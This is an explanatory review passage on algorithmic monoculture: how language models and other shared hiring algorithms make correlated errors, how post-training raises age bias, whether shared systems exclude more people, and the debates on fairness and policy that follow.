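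When two models both got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

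The random baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Jo and colleagues, using data from the same two leaderboards, found that allowing for question difficulty removed much of the excess agreement. But when every model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant is no better off if the mistake was easy to make.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. In their simulated market, every firm used the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When all the firms used one model, they interviewed the same quarter, so 75% of applicants got no interview. If 20 firms chose at random and independently, only about 0.3% would get none. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none.

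Variety among models therefore helped a great deal, but it still left far more people without an interview than independent decisions would have. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, as the authors note. The experiment also gave every model the same instructions, whereas real employers would write their own. This may matter, because *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) found that the 50 language models it studied resemble one another, but that varying the prompt produces some diversity.

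### The effect of post-training

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked which stage of training makes language models agree with one another. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten openly available models from different developers. A base model has only learned to predict text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and give useful answers, which produces the post-trained model.

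The researchers built 760 tests across 76 occupations. Each test presented a job vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a Black or white, male or female, younger or older person, and left everything else the same. They ran each of the eight versions 20 times on each of ten models. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the models chose that candidate less than half the time.

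By this measure, base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model had independently favoured either candidate with equal probability, the figure would be about 1%. The post-trained models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy, which Bone and colleagues say explains most of the increase.

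"Exclusion" is a strong word for this result, because all ten models compared the candidate with the same single rival. The clearly weaker candidate of the two would count as excluded even if they would have beaten most other people. The overall rise from 5.6% to 17.3% may therefore largely reflect better judgement, and the experiment can't show how many people would fail across a whole job market.

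The differences between demographic groups are stronger evidence, because the candidate's qualifications and the rival stay the same, so harder cases can't explain the gap. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. Shifts on race and gender were less consistent, and the models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly.

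The developer of the Olmo family of models has published versions from successive stages of post-training. The bias against older candidates grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. This stage also improved the matching of candidates to jobs the most. Developers often use the same public datasets for this stage, which would fit the component-sharing hypothesis, but Bone and colleagues did not test whether shared data caused the bias.

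### When firms have to fill their jobs

In these experiments, a firm's decision about one applicant doesn't depend on what other firms do, but in a real market, a firm whose first choice takes a job elsewhere will turn to someone else. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one job to fill. The number of people without a job was the same however the firms chose, so their choices affected only who got the jobs.

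When all firms used the same language model, they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. But the applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Applying to more firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

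Hedden and Raghavan studied hiring quality in a more abstract simulation with 1,000 candidates, which drew press coverage in October 2026. They compared a single shared algorithm, a set of different algorithms, and an "ensemble" that combines the different algorithms' scores into one ranking for every firm. The ensemble did best and the single algorithm did worst. The ensemble is also a monoculture, since it gives every firm the same ranking, so the single algorithm did worst because it relied on one source of judgement, not because firms ranked candidates identically.

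An ensemble averages the scores of several models so that errors in different directions cancel out. With enough models, this removes nearly all of the error if the models' errors are independent, but only part of it if they are correlated. In the résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues collected, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging any number of models could reduce the variance of the error by at most about 35%. The true correlation may be lower, because the researchers measured every model against the same human ratings, and any mistake in those ratings looks like an error that all the models share.

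Accuracy matters as well as variety. In Kim and colleagues' market, firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used one of five recent models, each from a different company, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining the scores of many employers' systems is feasible in practice.

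## Whether being failed by every system is a distinct harm, and what policy has made of it

Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2022 that being rejected by every employer can be a serious harm even when none of the separate rejections is. Such rejection is not always unjust, because when there are more applicants than jobs, some people will go without work however employers choose.

### The argument from equal standing

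They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that in a just society people relate to one another as equals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need access to work, education and credit to stand as equals in society.
2. One refusal leaves other chances open, but refusal everywhere does not.
3. Shared algorithms make refusal everywhere more likely.
4. So monoculture can wrong people even when each decision, taken alone, is defensible.

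People whom every employer rejects cannot choose an occupation, and people whom every college rejects will struggle to develop their talents. Bommasani and colleagues argue that this consistent exclusion risks creating a hierarchy of esteem or domination, in which those at the bottom cannot deal with others as equal citizens.

The second premise relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom autonomy requires a sufficient range of varied opportunities. On this view the harm has a threshold, which is why H counts only people whom every decision-maker fails. "Picking on the Same Person" acknowledges in a footnote that losing most opportunities may be harmful enough in some settings, which H would miss. H also counts people whom the moral argument doesn't cover. Someone who applies to two employers and is rejected by both counts as a systemic failure in the data, though many other employers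 may still be open to them. In the pymetrics simulation, nobody failed all 495 models.

The paper concedes that the harm depends on context, since it may be right to reject some people for every job, even when there are vacancies. The third premise is empirical, and the 2022 experiments support it better for shared data than for shared models.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on a single theory of justice. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. For example, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman argue that this alone doesn't wrong the other applicants, because applicants have no general right to a sensible hiring process, although a promise or a law against discrimination can give them specific rights.

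Creel and Hellman's view changes when many employers apply the same rule. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a training dataset all happened to be poor employees, and an algorithm learned to reject anyone who studied there. If a whole industry used it, even a well-qualified graduate of the college could not find work in that industry. Creel and Hellman say that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. The only justification for a rule that does predict performance is that it helps employers, which may not be enough when the exclusion is severe. Making the algorithm more accurate would therefore not always remove the wrong.

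### Whether monoculture shuts out more people

Hedden and Raghavan reject the third premise for hiring. If firms hire in turn and all use the same ranking, the runner-up at the first firm becomes the top candidate at the next. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking.

Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture the firms share one of six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. Under polyculture each firm has its own ranking, so there are 36 possible pairs. C gets no job in the six pairs where Firm 1 puts A first (two rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (three rankings), or in the six where Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C. C's chance of getting no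 job is therefore 12/36, the same as the 2/6 under monoculture.

The result is different if each firm interviews its top two candidates. Under monoculture, C gets no interview whenever the shared ranking puts C last. Under polyculture, C gets no interview only if both firms rank C last, which happens in four of the 36 pairs of rankings.

| | One shared ranking | Two independent rankings |
|---|---|---|
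| Each firm hires one person: chance that C gets no job | 2/6 | 12/36 |
| Each firm interviews two people: chance that C gets no interview | 2/6 | 4/36 |

There are four interviews either way. Under monoculture, two people get two each and the third gets none. Both firms can interview A, but once A has taken a job, the other firm must hire someone else. Monoculture can therefore raise total exclusion either when decision-makers judge each person against a fixed standard or when one person can receive the same good from all of them. It can't when they fill a fixed number of places and each person can take only one.

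Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, polyculture would leave fewer people jobless, but it would do so by creating more jobs, which they see no reason to expect. This is a good answer for final hiring, but it doesn't apply to speech recognition, where serving one user well takes nothing from another. Lending is harder to classify. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score is using a threshold, but Hedden and Raghavan treat the number of loans as nearly fixed, because lenders have limited money and borrowers can take on only so much debt. They also mention an exception in hiring, where firms that all pursue the same candidates may fail to fill some posts.

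In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that exclusion at the screening stage matters in itself. On Creel's view, candidates have a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. People whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than shift it to others.

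Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants whom an algorithm screens out still had a chance while they were preparing their applications, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. Getting through the screen may bring confidence or interview practice, and may even be good in itself, but they think it is usually worth little without a job. The comparison suits applicants who could have improved their scores, but it is less convincing for someone whom the algorithm marks down for a trait they can't change. Even if nobody knew the result in advance, nothing that person did would have altered it.

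### Groups, chances and repeated rounds

Even if the number of jobless people stays the same, monoculture might concentrate joblessness in one social group, since one algorithm seems more likely to be biased against a group than many algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan show that polyculture can also shut out a whole group, so the likelihood of bias doesn't settle the matter. Their example has 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Under monoculture, a group of ten loses out entirely only if the shared ranking puts all ten at the bottom. Under polyculture, they can lose out without ranking low anywhere, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite.

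If the rankings are random, the chance that any particular ten people are the ones left without jobs is about one in 17 trillion under either arrangement. If every available algorithm puts all the members of some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a whole group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still can. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct when one ranking determines who gets hired.

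Real algorithms fit neither extreme well, because their biases are usually partial and often shared. Most of the language models that Bone and colleagues tested became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, so an older applicant would gain little if employers used several of those models instead of one.

Another version of the objection is that monoculture may give each candidate a chance of either 0% or 100%, while polyculture leaves most people somewhere in between. The philosopher John Broome argues that when people have equal claims to something indivisible, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates have unequal claims, because some are better qualified. Broome would still give weaker candidates a smaller chance rather than none, but Hedden and Raghavan find it far from obvious that fairness requires this.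 Even if Broome is right, monoculture could come closer to the ideal. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving each 50%. A shared algorithm can also include some randomness.

Exclusion that lasts for years does more to create a social hierarchy than exclusion in a single round. Suppose two firms each hire one person a year, and everyone reapplies when the year ends. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. Under monoculture, reversing the shared ranking would have given a job to whoever had come last. But changing the order in which firms hire can affect who gets a job under polyculture, and it can't under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either arrangement could produce more long-term joblessness.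 If firms judge candidates more accurately under polyculture, they may also reject the same weak candidates more consistently.

### Whether monoculture leaves out the wrong people

A separate objection is that monoculture makes decisions worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan explain why with a hiring committee that has ranked the candidates, hired the first, and now needs a second. It can take the next name on its list or meet again and produce a fresh ranking. Under common models of ranking error, the fresh ranking gives a better second hire on average. Two firms that share an algorithm both hire from the same ranking, like a committee that takes the next name on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

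*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to markets with many firms, where applicants also have preferences. Each firm's score is an applicant's true value plus some random error, and an applicant gets a job if at least one score is above a common cut-off. Under polyculture, firms score applicants separately, so an applicant's highest score determines whether they get a job. With enough firms, that score separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, even if each firm judges badly. Under monoculture, all firms share one score, so a single error can shut a strong applicant out of every job.

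This restores part of the exclusion argument. Monoculture leaves the same number of people without jobs, but more of them are people whom firms would have hired if they had judged applicants correctly. The result holds only if errors are independent across firms and very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg in which large errors are common and, with enough firms, polyculture does no better than hiring at random.

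Monoculture benefits some applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who are hired get jobs they like better, and in Peng and Garg's model they all get their first choice. Monoculture also makes sending many applications less useful, which may reduce the advantage of wealthier applicants. In American college admissions, applicants who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

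The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that it can hinder learning. If an early mistake makes a good candidate look weak, firms that share information may never try that person again. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever looked better so far. When the people were split into groups that didn't share results with each other, they were collectively more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better option. Polyculture also did better in a simulation of hiring with 100 candidates and 200 rounds, even though firms that can't all hire the same person have to try others.

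They answer both objections by proposing to combine the algorithms into an ensemble, which could match Peng and Garg's polyculture by giving each candidate the highest score from any of them. In the hiring simulation, the ensemble chose better candidates over time than polyculture did and produced about as much information. But someone would have to pay for all that information. If one firm uses a personality test and another studies social media, the builder of a central system may decide that adding the second source isn't worth the cost.

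In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study firms that choose their own sources of advice. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2, meaning that the total value of the candidates hired under the best combination of choices is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm gains by switching alone.

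The proof starts with the candidates whom firms would hire under the best combination. If earlier firms in the equilibrium have already taken candidates worth at least half of their total value, the equilibrium is worth at least that half. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the relevant firms choose, and they could get at least that much on average by switching to their choices in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must be worth at least half the total in this case too.

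Kleinberg and colleagues call this bound reassuring, though it allows a loss of up to half, which is not small. It assumes that each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The more systematic bias undermines this assumption, the weaker the bound becomes, and it can disappear altogether. The bound concerns the total value of the people hired, so it doesn't limit how many capable people firms wrongly leave out.

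### Pluralism and randomization

Fairness researchers have usually audited one model at a time. Measuring outcome homogenization requires them to track the same person's results across systems, as later studies of commercial products and pymetrics did. Those studies share authors with the 2022 paper, so they are more a continuation of its research programme than evidence of its wider influence.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, including Creel, cite the 2022 study in a broader argument about equal opportunity. They use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. In an imaginary society where only warriors have wealth and respect, a test for warriors would be a severe bottleneck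 even if every child had the same training. Jain and colleagues argue that a shared hiring algorithm can also be a severe bottleneck, and that society should open more paths to success, in some cases by having algorithms use different features and values. Offering a choice of vendors would not be enough, since two vendors can reward the same traits. The argument also partly avoids the fixed-jobs objection because it concerns how few ways there are to succeed.

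Creel and Hellman prefer randomization. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model recommends all of them except Alice, and another recommends all except Juan. The models are equally accurate, so an employer loses no accuracy by picking one at random for each decision. If five employers all use the first model, they all reject Alice. If each picks a model at random, the chance that all five reject her falls to 1 in 32. Creel and Hellman recommend this partly because the employer doesn't need to know whom its algorithm has misjudged.

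Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the case for randomization to scarce goods in general, using Broome's account of fairness. They argue that a lottery respects the claims of people who end up with nothing, and that always choosing the same candidates prevents decision-makers from learning. When the number of places is fixed, however, randomization only changes who goes without. The case for it is strongest when candidates are about equally good or the algorithm is unreliable, and weaker when the algorithm reliably identifies a clearly better candidate.

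### Obstacles to correcting it, and the policy response

Bommasani and colleagues identified three practical obstacles to detecting and fixing homogenization in 2022. Vendors rarely reveal which data and models they use, so outsiders can't easily tell where there is a monoculture. Auditors can measure homogenization without seeing inside a system, but they have to link each person's results across organisations, which privacy rules may prevent. Finally, no single employer causes the problem, and one employer can't always fix it alone. An employer may benefit immediately from a more accurate algorithm, while the harm to applicants builds up slowly.

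The authors also warn against treating H as a target. It can fall even as employers shut out more people.

In the 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues made four recommendations, aimed mainly at the United States:

- Regulators and auditors should measure adverse impact separately for each position.
- Agencies should improve their monitoring of the labour market so that they can detect systemic rejection.
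- Agencies should find out how common algorithmic monoculture is in hiring.
- Legislators should consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to hiring algorithms.

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates hiring algorithms directly and provides for bias audits. But the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of it. Merging the data could hide the disparities the study found in individual pymetrics positions. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which has limited its effect.

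Discrimination law wouldn't help everyone who is rejected by every employer, because the reason may have nothing to do with race, age or gender. US agencies also lack suitable data. Companies with at least 100 employees report the make-up of their workforce each year, but these totals don't track applicants across firms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or look for signs of exclusion in surveys of how long people search for work. Counting vendors isn't enough to detect the problem, since models from different companies can reject the same people.

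The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the main duties for such systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. On researcher access, Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to make data available to researchers.

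### When many institutions fail at once

The 2022 study also touches on systemic risk. A footnote mentions that Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had raised a similar concern about foundation models at about the same time. The similarity does not show that Gensler drew on the study.

In finance, the main danger is often to institutions rather than individual applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote after the 2008 financial crisis that lenders' converging methods of assessing credit had "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". Bommasani and colleagues point out a similar risk in hiring, where a long outage at a large vendor such as HireVue could disrupt recruitment at thousands of employers.

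Many institutions can fail together without all of them failing the same person. Suppose ten banks have separate customers but use the same model to predict defaults. If the model underestimates losses in a recession, all ten lose money. H would still be 1, because each customer deals with only one bank. Conversely, ten banks could all refuse the same reliable borrower for years and remain financially sound.

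The remedies differ as well. If all ten banks chose at random from the same set of models for each application, that borrower would have a better chance of getting a loan from one of them. But every bank would end up with much the same mix of loans, so an error shared by all the models would still affect every bank at once.
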